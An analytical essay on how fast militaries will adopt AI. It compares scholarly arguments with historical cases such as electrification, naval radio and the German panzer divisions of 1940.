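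War provides much less of what helps AI succeed in business. Information is patchy and the enemy fakes some of it, wars are too rare and too different from each other to provide much practice, and no court makes the enemy follow the rules. Generals, allies and elected leaders may not even agree on what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay therefore thinks a model's success in business is little evidence of how it will perform in combat.

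His main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Missiles arrive so fast that computers would have had to run the battle. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the project's computing panel and published his reasons:

- The software would need assumptions about how enemy warheads and decoys behave, and the enemy could change some of that behavior on the day of the attack.
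- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it had to work.
- Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Helicopters had flown programmers out to Navy ships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

Parnas was writing about software that followed rules programmers wrote by hand, while today's systems learn patterns from data. His testing problem remains for any system that has to work the first time, but a long war gives militaries a chance to test systems in combat. According to *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, by the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan (2026), Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" program gives foreign arms makers real-time performance data from the front. Lindsay's claim that war offers few chances to train AI is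 therefore much weaker for drones in Ukraine than it would be for a first naval battle over Taiwan.

Lindsay also objects to scenarios that pit a new weapon against an unchanged enemy. He grants that a drone swarm might quickly defeat a present-day infantry company, but argues that the company would probably have changed by the time such swarms existed. An economy that can produce machine guns rarely arms its soldiers with spears. He admits exceptions, such as the battle of Omdurman, where one side had modern guns and the other mostly didn't, but thinks armies have strong reasons not to repeat them. This objection weakens the case for a decisive advantage that depends on surprise, but it applies less to a contest in which both sides adapt and one adapts much better.

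He expects armed forces to use AI mostly where conditions are already orderly, and to make other parts of their work more orderly so that AI can function there. This would add procedures and administrative complexity, changing how a military runs, but it need not take a mission away from anyone.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, an earlier article in the journal International Security, Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb explain why AI could make people more important in war. They treat machine learning as a way to make prediction cheap. Prediction includes filling in missing information about the present, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank.

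When something gets cheaper, demand tends to rise for its complements, the things people use with it, so cheaper bread helps sell butter. The main complements of prediction are data, which makes it possible, and judgment, which means deciding what matters and which mistakes are worth risking.

A program may put the odds that a truck is carrying missiles at 80%, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to fire, and whether the answer changes if the truck is parked beside a clinic. If analysts used to find one such truck a week and the program finds a hundred a day, officers face far more of these decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that militaries with AI will become more complex as they try to cope, and that enemies will target their data and judgment.

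Sullivan reports that, with AI tools, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day during the war, more than 700 times the earlier rate. Each target requires a judgment about how much civilian harm a strike would justify.

Even if AI increases the need for human judgment, people may not exercise it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who has to approve every AI decision may become a rubber stamp. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", ideally so that people can spend more time on higher-level choices. An engineer who sets the program to flag trucks at 80% confidence and ignore them at 70% has made part of the commander's decision months in advance.

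The economics supports the claim that armed forces will need human judgment, but it doesn't show whose judgment it will be. If an engineer at a private company exercises that judgment, the military has lost some control, even though every brigade still has its old mission.

### The case against reorganizing yet

Morgan Plummer, a former US defense official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends the slow adoption of AI that the others predict. In *The Case for Caution* (2025), he argues that the Pentagon habitually redesigns itself around technologies that then disappoint.

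Plummer's main example is the "Pentomic" Army of the 1950s. The US Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it scrapped its regimental system and built each division from five battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. The weapons proved politically unusable. The battle groups were too small to fight for long, and their scattered command posts couldn't direct them properly. By his account, the episode lasted nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had.

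In the early 2000s the Army began another reorganization, based on Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned formations. The technology did not mature, and the Pentagon cancelled the program at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Plummer thinks AI is still too unreliable to justify a third attempt. Language models produce false statements that sound confident, and simple camouflage can fool image recognition. In one test, marines hidden in a cardboard box walked up to an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. The Pentagon also runs much of its work on separate networks and 1970s mainframes, which can't safely host advanced models.

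He would use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration. Before going further, he wants:

- a program of record, with funding for several years, to replace the old computer systems;
- an independent team that tries to break each AI system before forces use it to find and strike targets;
- more field experiments by the services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces from all services in a region or for a function;
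- a delay on any proposal to reorganize around AI until the people who operate it know it and trust it.

Much of this would be sensible even if AI turned out to be revolutionary, since a military that wants to reorganize later will need working computers and experienced officers. His history is less persuasive because he draws it almost entirely from reorganizations that failed. A fair count would also include failures to reorganize, such as those that hurt France and Britain in 1940. The evidence on unreliable models is also likely to become outdated sooner than the evidence on old mainframes.

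The Army's Pentomic reorganization is also a problem for the argument that existing institutions will absorb AI. If an army as tradition-bound as the American one could scrap its regiments for an unproven technology, bureaucratic inertia is a weaker safeguard than Plummer suggests when he credits it with saving the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm. But the Army later abandoned the design, and a new AI command would likewise be weak evidence of lasting change until it had survived a few budgets and a change of leadership.

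### A bottleneck calculation

A standard formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows where the two sides disagree:

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes those tasks. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A weapon might normally take ten years to get from first design to trained units. If AI speeds up only design and software, which take up 30% of that time, and makes that work ten times faster, three years shrink to less than four months. The other seven years don't change, so the weapon arrives after about 7.3 years, an overall speed-up of 1.37 times. If AI instead speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the weapon arrives in just under two years, a speed-up of 5.3 times.

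| Share of work accelerated (*p*) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant | Ten-year program at 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 7.3 years |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 years |

Better AI barely helps in the first row, because even if design were instant, seven years of other work would remain. Aschenbrenner expects a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is a twentyfold speed-up, which requires *p* to be at least 0.95 no matter how capable the AI becomes.

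Much of the dispute is therefore over *p*. Both sides can agree that AI will write code and search designs very quickly and still disagree about the later steps. Simulation may replace some flight tests, but somebody has to check the simulation against real flights. Production needs machine tools, explosives and skilled workers. A crew can learn a new console in a week, but a brigade needs repeated exercises to learn a new way of fighting. Approval time can shrink the most, because frightened politicians and generals can waive in a day requirements that normally take a year to meet.

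The value of *p* also differs greatly between weapons. A software update for a drone needs no new factory and perhaps an afternoon of testing, so AI could speed up nearly all of the work. An aircraft carrier spends years in a shipyard, so AI could speed up a smaller share. Faster AI should therefore favor forces whose weapons are quick to test and build, and a state with many such weapons could gain on one with large ships. That would be a systemic shift in Mitre's sense, and it follows from the same bottlenecks that the argument for absorption relies on.

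The formula oversimplifies by assuming that the steps happen one after another and that their content stays fixed, whereas an army at war overlaps steps and drops some. Plummer's independent testers would deliberately keep part of the work slow, on the view that a weapon isn't ready until someone has tried to break it.

### Military AI as an "abnormal" technology

Sullivan argues that armed forces lack the constraints that usually slow the adoption of a new technology. He accepts that AI may be a normal technology in business, but he thinks militaries are adopting it very quickly.

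Rivalry is one reason militaries may adopt AI less gradually than other institutions. An army that waits a year for better software may meet an enemy that didn't, a risk that a hospital doesn't face, so military leaders plan for the worst case. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy calls adoption a race in which "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned systems. It also directs officials to review the funding of exercises that make too little use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organizations trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved itself on lesser ones, but the strategy discourages that caution.

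The people who choose the technology also suffer little when it fails. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It could afford to let some of them fail, because taxpayers cover the loss. Civilians near a battlefield may suffer far more. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm one strike at a time, so if AI finds many more lawful targets, total deaths can rise sharply even if every strike is legal.

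Secrecy hides the failures of military AI. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but no outsider can establish how often Israel's targeting software was wrong. In the United States, classification and state-secrets rules keep much of the evidence out of court.

Sullivan offers strong evidence that militaries buy and use AI quickly. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as it began operations against Iran in early 2026, less than three years after the model's first release. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that slow adoption would remain the norm in high-stakes work, but they exempted military AI, and their prediction now seems to depend on that exemption.

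But the military can buy and use AI quickly without reorganizing. None of Sullivan's examples shows an existing body losing a mission or its authority. An existing Pentagon office signed the four contracts, and GenAI.mil gave existing staff a new tool. The threat to exercise funding comes closest, because it could move money, though only among existing units. The sums are also small so far. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defense budget, and that the real competition is over which organizational culture can adopt it. He thinks large networked swarms will probably change warfare, but over the next several decades.

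Some of the conditions that Sullivan describes may even delay reorganization. Factories learned to use electric motors through experiments across many industries. An army that classifies its failures and rewards officers for reporting success learns less from its own experiments, so it can buy AI quickly and keep using it badly. If taxpayers cover the loss, its leaders also have less reason to reorganize so that the next tool works better.

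Ukraine is a different case because its own army loses lives and territory when a weapon fails. Foreign manufacturers do pass the risks of testing on to Ukrainians, as Sullivan says, but the army has every reason to find out what doesn't work and change how it fights. If rivalry forces militaries to reorganize around AI, the signs should appear in Ukraine well before the Pentagon, which can spend heavily without changing its commands.

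## Electricity in armed forces, 1870s to 1945

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow change is the electric factory, but factories have no enemy pressing them to change faster. Ding and Dafoe concluded that armies and navies electrified in the same gradual way. Few scholars had studied military electrification before them, even though informed observers after the Second World War ranked electricity with aircraft and submarines as the great influences on twentieth-century naval warfare.

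Ding and Dafoe call this process a general-purpose military transformation. In their account, a general-purpose technology improves many kinds of military work, so no single weapon accounts for its effect. The technology also makes civilian industry more productive, which lets a country build more and better weapons of every kind. Both effects take decades because units first need new skills, equipment and organization. They consider the transformation complete once the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, which happened for electricity during the Second World War.

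More controversially, Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to favor militaries with close links to a strong civilian industry, whichever uses turn out to matter. A navy's money, traditions and tactics affect whether it adopts a particular innovation, such as the submarine. But every military use of electricity draws on the same electricians, suppliers and power networks, most of which serve civilians.

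### Death rays and searchlights

In the late nineteenth century, experts and popular writers mostly expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons. In 1889 a trade journal imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. As late as 1911, a Chicago magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning and guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

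None of these weapons appeared. Armed forces instead used electricity in more ordinary equipment, such as searchlights that protected harbors from night attack, circuits that fired guns, and telephones. On warships these devices gradually merged into a single system, in which dynamos powered the searchlights, instruments measured the enemy's position, and wires carried the captain's orders. The dreadnought, the battleship type that made its predecessors obsolete, depended on such a system. With electric communications and range finders, the crew could control a ship's heavy guns at long range from one central position.

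Armed forces also began to jam and intercept each other's radio signals. In 1904 Russian operators jammed the transmissions of Japanese battleships. During the First World War the British tracked German submarines by their radio traffic, which many considered the single most important reason for the submarines' defeat. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

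The forecasters correctly expected electricity to change war but were wrong about how. Their mistakes are a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about AI weapons, but they don't rule such weapons out, since someone who predicted an atomic bomb in 1911 would have been correct.

Electricity's effects on production came later, once each factory machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then standardize their work and expand their plants, which made mass production possible. In the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centers so that war plants would have enough. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil calls America's rapid mobilization instrumental in the victory, and that mobilization was powered by a 46% rise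 in the country's use of fuels and primary electricity between 1939 and 1944. Allied planners ranked electricity among their top bombing targets in Germany.

It is hard to say how much of that output to credit to electricity, because American factories also had abundant oil and a huge home market, and they were not bombed. The indirect effect is probably the largest in the case, and the one Ding and Dafoe are least able to measure.

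### How long radio took

Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Ding and Dafoe trace how radio and the electric firing of guns spread through two kinds of military force.

| Innovation | First military use | First use in war | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | The Royal Navy's "patchy global network", 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | Aircraft, 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | German air force, 1938 |
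| Electric firing in navies | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, by 1914 |
| Electrically powered guns in armies | General Electric's minigun, 1950s | Vietnam War | 10,000 bought during the Vietnam War |

The Royal Navy had radios in the fleet 12 years after Hertz's experiment, but it took another 14 to build a network, which still had gaps. Director firing, in which one position aims and fires a ship's main guns, reached half the battle fleet about forty years after the first electric firing circuits. Hertz had also discovered that radio waves reflect, and radar depends on this, but it became important in war only around 1940.

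These dates support a long delay for the leading navy. The other half of the table is weaker evidence of delay. Germany could not have equipped an air force much earlier, because the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have one, and it announced a new one only in 1935. The minigun was a new weapon that no army could have adopted before it was invented. The late dates therefore reflect the arrival of new platforms as well as slow organizations.

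The US Navy is a better example of organizational delay. It could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully. Before radio, a captain out of sight of land or flagship made his own decisions, but radio would let his superiors give him orders at any hour. Senior officers opposed it as a direct threat to their authority on board. Horowitz's theory predicts this kind of resistance when a technology disrupts the status of the people in charge.

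The officers were right that radio moved authority from the ship to headquarters, but that authority stayed inside the Navy. Ding and Dafoe describe few new organizations and no service that lost a mission because of electricity. Their main example of a new body is Britain's Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers, a repair corps founded in 1942, about seventy years after the first electric firing circuits. If the test is who holds missions and budgets, existing institutions absorbed electricity, although it changed how fleets fought.

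### Dependence on civilian industry

Before 1898, the American military preferred direct current, which flows one way through a wire, for all its projects. Civilian utilities were moving to alternating current, because transformers can raise its voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. The Army's coastal forts therefore needed separate generating systems, which became more expensive to maintain. The Army eventually accepted the civilian standard because it could not electrify widely otherwise.

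The Army gave up its choice of standard but kept full control over how it used the power. Ding and Dafoe don't report any utility that set conditions or cut off service.

Militaries found it harder to get skilled electrical workers than to get electricity. Shortly before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Soldiers also received food and lodging, so the real gap was smaller, but the Army still had to compete for electricians with factories, railways and power companies. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer and inventor, wrote in 1896 that electrical companies and university departments had invested many times more in research than the country had invested in all its ships. Through the First World War, even leading militaries relied on volunteer technical reserves to maintain their electrical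 equipment.

The pay gap shows why Ding and Dafoe think a large pool of ordinary specialists matters more than a few brilliant ones. An army can usually afford a dozen experts, but it can't outbid the rest of the economy for the thousands of people who keep equipment working in every unit, so its country needs to have plenty of them.

### Britain, Russia and the submarine

To test whether civilian industry decides who gains from electricity, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, which ranked as a great military power in 1914 and seemed to be growing stronger. Russia produced far less electricity, and its output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian factories could not replace them.

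The weakness hurt Russia at Tannenberg in August 1914, when German forces crushed one of its armies in East Prussia and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies in the campaign had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt messages properly, so the Germans knew their marching orders in detail. George Back, a former US Army signals chief, and the military historian George Thompson blamed the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication".

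Britain could draw on a much larger industry. Its wartime radio intelligence employed some of the country's best electrical engineers. Ding and Dafoe also examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription at a tribunal in Middlesex. Of those who claimed to be more useful to the nation in their civilian jobs, far more worked in electricity than in chemicals, steel or submarine building. This suggests that the war effort relied heavily on electrical workers, though every appellant had a reason to exaggerate.

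Russia's armed forces promoted electrical technology by training scientists, paying for research and foreign travel, subsidizing domestic firms and offering their own bases as test sites. These efforts worked in narrow fields. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. But the school's staff were one of the few groups of electrical experts in Russia, and the military could not create a national profession of electricians by itself.

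Russia was poorer than Britain and may have had more conservative officers. Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether these differences explain Russia's failure with electricity. If they did, Russia should have done badly with other new technologies too, including submarines. Modern submarines appeared around 1900 and also changed naval warfare, but they had only a few uses, mainly attack and scouting, and needed a small group of specialists. They spread quickly, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them.

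The Russian navy nearly kept pace with foreign navies in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and its best classes equaled foreign ones. In 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the world's first submarine minelayer. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines there. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea.

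The comparison is clever, but it controls for less than it seems to:

- The Baltic was home water for Russia and a side theater for Britain, so the sinkings there do not compare the two submarine fleets as a whole.
- Submarines belonged to the Russian navy, while Tannenberg was a disaster for the army. The navy may simply have been the better organization.
- Submerged submarines ran on electric motors. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines, which was one of the main shortcomings of its boats. The control case was therefore partly a case of electrification.

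Russia could build good mines and submarines and jam an enemy's radio, but its army could not send secure orders across a battlefield. A shortage of ordinary electrical skill explains this combination better than general poverty does.

Germany would have been a harder test than Russia because it had one of the world's strongest electrical industries and used it well at Tannenberg, but still lost the war. A strong industrial base may be necessary for a military to exploit a general-purpose technology but not enough to decide who wins. The US Navy hesitated over radio for 15 years even though the country had many electrical engineers, which suggests the same.

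### Whether commercial technology narrows gaps

Other scholars expect technologies that come from private companies to help weaker militaries catch up. Horowitz made this argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Companies sell their products abroad and copy each other for profit, and AI researchers publish much of their work. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less. Military leads should therefore be short. Wealthy countries with few soldiers, such as Australia or Israel, also have a strong incentive to use AI in place of people.

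His historical example is the railroad. It let armies move and supply troops far faster than before, but merchants also wanted to ship goods quickly. They helped cover much of the world with track, so no country could keep an advantage in railroads.

In *Technological change and international relations* (2019), the political scientist Daniel Drezner similarly expected general-purpose technologies to even out differences between states more than "prestige" technologies such as space programs, which cost more at the outset and depend more on governments. He argued that a technology's effect on world politics depends on its nature and on how far the public sector drives it.

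Ding and Dafoe reply that this confuses getting a technology with using it well. An army that bought a dynamo still had to make different changes for each use of electricity, since a searchlight crew needed different skills from a radio operator. Militaries that lagged behind had to make all of these changes while short of engineers. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology preserves or widens existing gaps between militaries if the strongest ones also have the best links to civilian industry.

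The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both predictions are conditional. Horowitz expects gaps to narrow only if the algorithms that armies need are close to commercial ones. He also says it is possible that the most valuable military systems will have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a battle at machine speed might be one example, and systems in the field also need protection from hacking and deception. If such systems are hard to copy, or if only the richest countries can afford to train them, the leading powers will pull further ahead of other countries, though they may still overtake one another.

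Horowitz is mainly concerned with how soon a rival can obtain a capability, and Ding and Dafoe with how many parts of a military can use it, so they can both be right about the same country. A weak state might quickly get enough drones that find targets by themselves to inflict heavy losses on an invader, yet still take decades to use AI in its logistics, intelligence and arms industry. Its disadvantage against a stronger state would then be smaller in a particular fight but still large in a long war.

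Ding and Dafoe are less useful on who leads now. They cite a 2021 judgment that Russia's civilian AI sector has very little international presence, and a 2013 book that found weak links between China's military and civilian information technology. Applying their theory requires current evidence on those links, and Chinese technology has changed a lot since 2013.

### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

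Ding extended the argument from armies to whole economies in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. An older theory holds that countries rise by dominating a few new industries, or "leading sectors". Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding argues that Japan did not because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's.

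Ding gives a similar account of the decades around 1900. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through many of its industries. Ding attributes such success to "skill infrastructure", the schools and training systems that produce large numbers of competent engineers. Examples include evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age. By this measure, he thinks the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI.

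The book complicates the idea that general-purpose technologies protect existing leads. Britain was the leading power at the start of the electrical age, and the United States overtook it. The country that spreads a technology best gains the most from it, whether or not that country already leads. Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia, a pair in which the leading power was also the better electrified. Comparing Britain with the United States would have shown a change in rank.

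*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's book and gives him space to respond. Drezner, whose earlier view the electricity article had criticized, found the history persuasive but the theory of limited use for the present. He argued that the theory identifies general-purpose technologies mainly in hindsight, and that if these technologies take decades to produce benefits, a shift in power begins long before any politician has a reason to act on it. He also thought the book "devoid of politics", because Ding says little about who loses when a technology spreads and what they do to stop it.

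The last objection is the most serious for military uses. The American officers who resisted radio were losers of this kind, and their opposition was political. A theory that attributes adoption to engineering schools and industry does not obviously account for them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related problem in the same roundtable by asking how Ding would recognize good skill infrastructure before seeing which country succeeds.

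David Kang doubts the Japanese case, arguing that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had a much smaller population and a political culture that was slow to reform. Ding answers that the challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person reached about 85%.

Ding addresses the problem of hindsight by pointing to work that uses patents to measure how general a technology is before its full effects arrive. He concedes that the politics deserves more research, and suggests that decentralized systems may be better at training the engineers a new technology requires. He tells policymakers who find the theory hard to apply that applying it is their job, but he warns them that excluding Chinese students would shrink America's pool of AI engineers.

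### Whether AI will take as long

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s, counting from the early 2010s breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind current AI. The influential articles they cite predicted substantial military effects within ten to twenty years.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of dates. It matches the forty years between the major electrical inventions and the takeoff of American electrification in the 1920s. But Ding and Dafoe date the end of the military transformation to the Second World War, which would add about twenty years and push the estimate for AI into the 2070s. They also mention in a footnote that newer general-purpose technologies may have taken less time to raise productivity, which would move the estimate earlier.

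Radio provides a more detailed timeline for comparison. The Royal Navy had radio sets 12 years after Hertz's experiment and a patchy network after 26. For AI, counting from 2012, the same intervals would end in 2024 and 2038. Fast civilian uptake mainly shortens the first interval, because companies develop and test the product before an army asks for it. GenAI.mil could offer frontier models partly because companies had already built them for civilians.

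The second interval is harder to shorten. Radio was already available when the US Navy's 15 years began, and the officers were the obstacle. Civilian experience may still help somewhat, since many recruits today have used a chatbot, whereas few sailors in 1900 had used a radio. But people who can adapt a model to a classified network or a targeting system are scarcer, and like the electricians of 1910, they can earn more elsewhere.

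Rivalry between states might shorten both intervals. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, because leaders fear falling behind. If power is spreading today, that would favor faster adoption of AI. But several great powers were arming against each other during the electrical age, and their militaries still took decades.

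Ding and Dafoe warn that the comparison with electricity is limited because some AI systems can act autonomously, but they don't say whether autonomy would speed up or slow down adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent might write the software that connects it to an old supply system, or train the clerks who use it. That would remove part of the work that made electrification slow. Wei and Solingen go further and ask whether AI, by replacing workers at an accelerating rate, could become the main driver of its own spread.

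Autonomy could also provoke more resistance than radio did, because radio only carried a superior's orders to the captain, while an autonomous system may make some of the captain's decisions. The delay is therefore likely to shrink most in office and software work, where AI can do some of the adapting and few careers depend on the old method. It should shrink least in combat commands, unless a war discredits the officers who object.

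## Tanks, aircraft and radio between the world wars

Britain had a far better electrical industry than Russia, so it is hard to say how much the two countries' organization mattered. The combustion engine allows a cleaner comparison, because France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, aircraft and radios by 1940. Germany defeated France in six weeks that year, although most German tanks were worse than those of its enemies. The three countries differed more in where they put this equipment and who commanded it than in what they had.

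### Similar machines, different organization

Germany built almost no tanks in the First World War, and the Treaty of Versailles then forbade it to have any and limited its army to 100,000 men. *Military Transformation and Legacy Forces* (Murray and O'Leary, 2002) describes how that army worked out a way of fighting before it had the machines. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, appointed 57 committees to study the last war. By 1923 the army had a doctrine in which infantry, artillery and other arms fought together and junior leaders made many of their own decisions. Its 1933 manual gave tanks a key role, although the army did not yet own any.

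In 1935 the German army set up its first three panzer (armored) divisions. It also formed separate tank battalions to support infantry, "light" divisions that mixed tanks with cavalry, and motorized infantry divisions. It tested them all in exercises. The army dropped the separate battalions in 1938, and after the invasion of Poland in 1939 it turned its four light divisions into panzer divisions.

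An article on Weapons and Warfare credits the French cavalry with the world's first standing armored division, formed two years before Germany's, though it was not fully operational until 1938. The army formed its heavier armored divisions much later, and the first two began training together only in February 1940. Most French theorists still thought of tanks as support for infantry.

Their reasons included the threat from antitank weapons. Henkin's *Big Three Revisited* quotes French instructions of 1936 that compared the effect of antitank weapons on tanks to that of machine guns on infantry. A retired French general pointed out in 1939 that a shell costing 150 francs could destroy a tank costing a million.

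Britain tested a mechanized force in 1927, when Germany had no tanks. By 1940 the British army in France was fully motorized. But tight budgets, public fear of bombing and the growth of the air force held back the army's work on radio and armor. Britain's only armored division reached France after the German attack had begun.

| May 1940 | France | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the west | 3,209 | 310 | 2,439 |
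| Main armored units on 10 May | Three armored and three light mechanized divisions, scattered along the front | One tank brigade | Ten panzer divisions, seven of them in one army group |
| Tanks for infantry support | A brigade of about 90 light tanks in each army | The tank brigade | No separate battalions after 1938 |
| Tank radios | Mostly in heavy tanks, and unreliable | In use, but without a doctrine that fully exploited them | Receivers in the tanks; two-way voice radio for platoon leaders |
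| Air support | Separate air force, few medium bombers | Separate air force, focused on bombing and home defense | Separate air force, with liaison officers in panzer divisions |

The tank figures come from Murray and O'Leary. Robert Doughty, then a US Army captain, used a lower French count that made the two sides about equal. By either count, France did not lose for lack of tanks. About 60% of the German tanks were Mark I and Mark II light tanks, which were already obsolete when mass production began in 1934. The Mark I carried only machine guns. France had 674 modern tanks that were in most respects better than Germany's best. Doughty blames the defeat on the French failure to concentrate them.

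### How an armored division worked

A panzer division combined tanks with infantry in vehicles, artillery, engineers and signals troops that could all keep pace with each other. AUSA's *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* describes the aim as a narrow, deep attack through a gap in the front. The attackers then strike headquarters, supply lines and rear units, so the enemy's front-line troops lose their orders and supplies even where they have not been defeated.

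In May 1940 the German attack went as follows:

1. Distraction. An army group of 26 infantry and three panzer divisions attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium, where the French expected the main blow. The best French and British units moved north to meet it.
2. Concentration. Seven panzer divisions drove through the forested hills of the Ardennes, which the French held thinly, and reached the river Meuse on the evening of 12 May.
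3. Breakthrough. The next day the divisions' infantry crossed the river with support from artillery and, in places, aircraft. They broke the French line within 24 hours, though some leading companies lost more than half their men. The tanks had to wait about 15 hours for engineers to build bridges.
4. Exploitation. The tanks then headed west and avoided strongpoints where they could. Commanders redirected them by radio and could get dive bombers overhead in 45 to 75 minutes. On 20 May they reached Abbeville, near the Channel coast, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.
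5. Consolidation. Infantry and artillery took over the captured ground.

French commanders could not react at this speed. Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, relied on telephones and couriers to keep his messages secure. Between 1923 and 1939, France spent only 0.15% of its military budget on radio and other communications. The historian Marc Bloch, a French staff officer in 1940, wrote that the "metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat" (quoted by CEPA).

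Good tanks achieved little when they attacked alone. On 17 May Colonel Charles de Gaulle used more than 200 tanks to drive German troops out of the village of Montcornet, but he had too little support to hold it and withdrew under air attack. Four days later the British attacked near Arras with 88 tanks and lost 60.

The German method also depended on changes in training and command. Newer German tanks had a crew of five, which left the commander free to watch the battle and use the radio, whereas a French tank commander also had to load the gun. Some German officers considered radio drills more important than gunnery. In 1935, before the army had a single panzer division, the General Staff ran a paper exercise with a panzer corps.

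The way commanders gave orders was as important as the radios. German commanders told subordinates what to achieve and left them to decide how. The American naval captains who resisted radio had feared that it would let headquarters run their ships, and it could have let headquarters run tanks too. In the panzer divisions, officers close to the fighting could instead use radio to act on what they saw.

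French doctrine called for a "methodical battle". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, it rested on the belief that modern firepower gave the defender an immense advantage. An army that planned to fight this way had less need for tank radios or quick decisions, and less reason to train for mobile warfare. Many reservists spent the winter before the attack digging positions. One of them, Pierre Roussel, complained in a diary quoted by Small Wars Journal that he hardly ever saw a rifle.

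### An old army with ten new divisions

Of the 136 German divisions in the campaign, ten were panzer divisions, eight were motorized infantry and 118 were ordinary infantry. The new armored force was less than 8% of the total, and most of the rest marched on foot. The bookseller Woodslane, summarizing a history by R. L. DiNardo, says that 75% of the German army relied on horses for transport. The army had 120,000 vehicles to France's 300,000, and half of its soldiers had only a few weeks' training.

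Germany had little choice about this mixture. It had almost no oil of its own, so a fully mechanized army might have run out of fuel even while defending the country. Hitler also feared that France would attack before he had rearmed, so he needed a large army quickly, but few German officers knew anything about tanks.

The panzer divisions belonged to the existing army and answered to its generals. They shared a doctrine with the infantry, so officers could move between the two. Erwin Rommel, for example, had no experience with panzer units when he took over the 7th Panzer Division, but within months he was leading it across France with great success.

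Many senior officers doubted the armored force. After one exercise, General Gerd von Rundstedt told Heinz Guderian, the force's best-known advocate, that it was "all nonsense". Most German generals opposed sending the tanks through the Ardennes, and the plan the army approved left out the independent dash to the Channel that Guderian wanted. Yet Rundstedt commanded the army group that made the main attack. Despite its doubts, the army's existing leadership created the new divisions, gave them the central role and took the credit.

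The French noticed how much of the old army remained in the German force that defeated them. *German Armored Army* (2020), which draws on a study by the French General Staff just after the 1940 armistice, stresses that German theorists expected tanks to succeed only together with other arms. It adds that Germany kept the "nation in arms", or mass army, even after it formed mechanized divisions.

### Independent air forces

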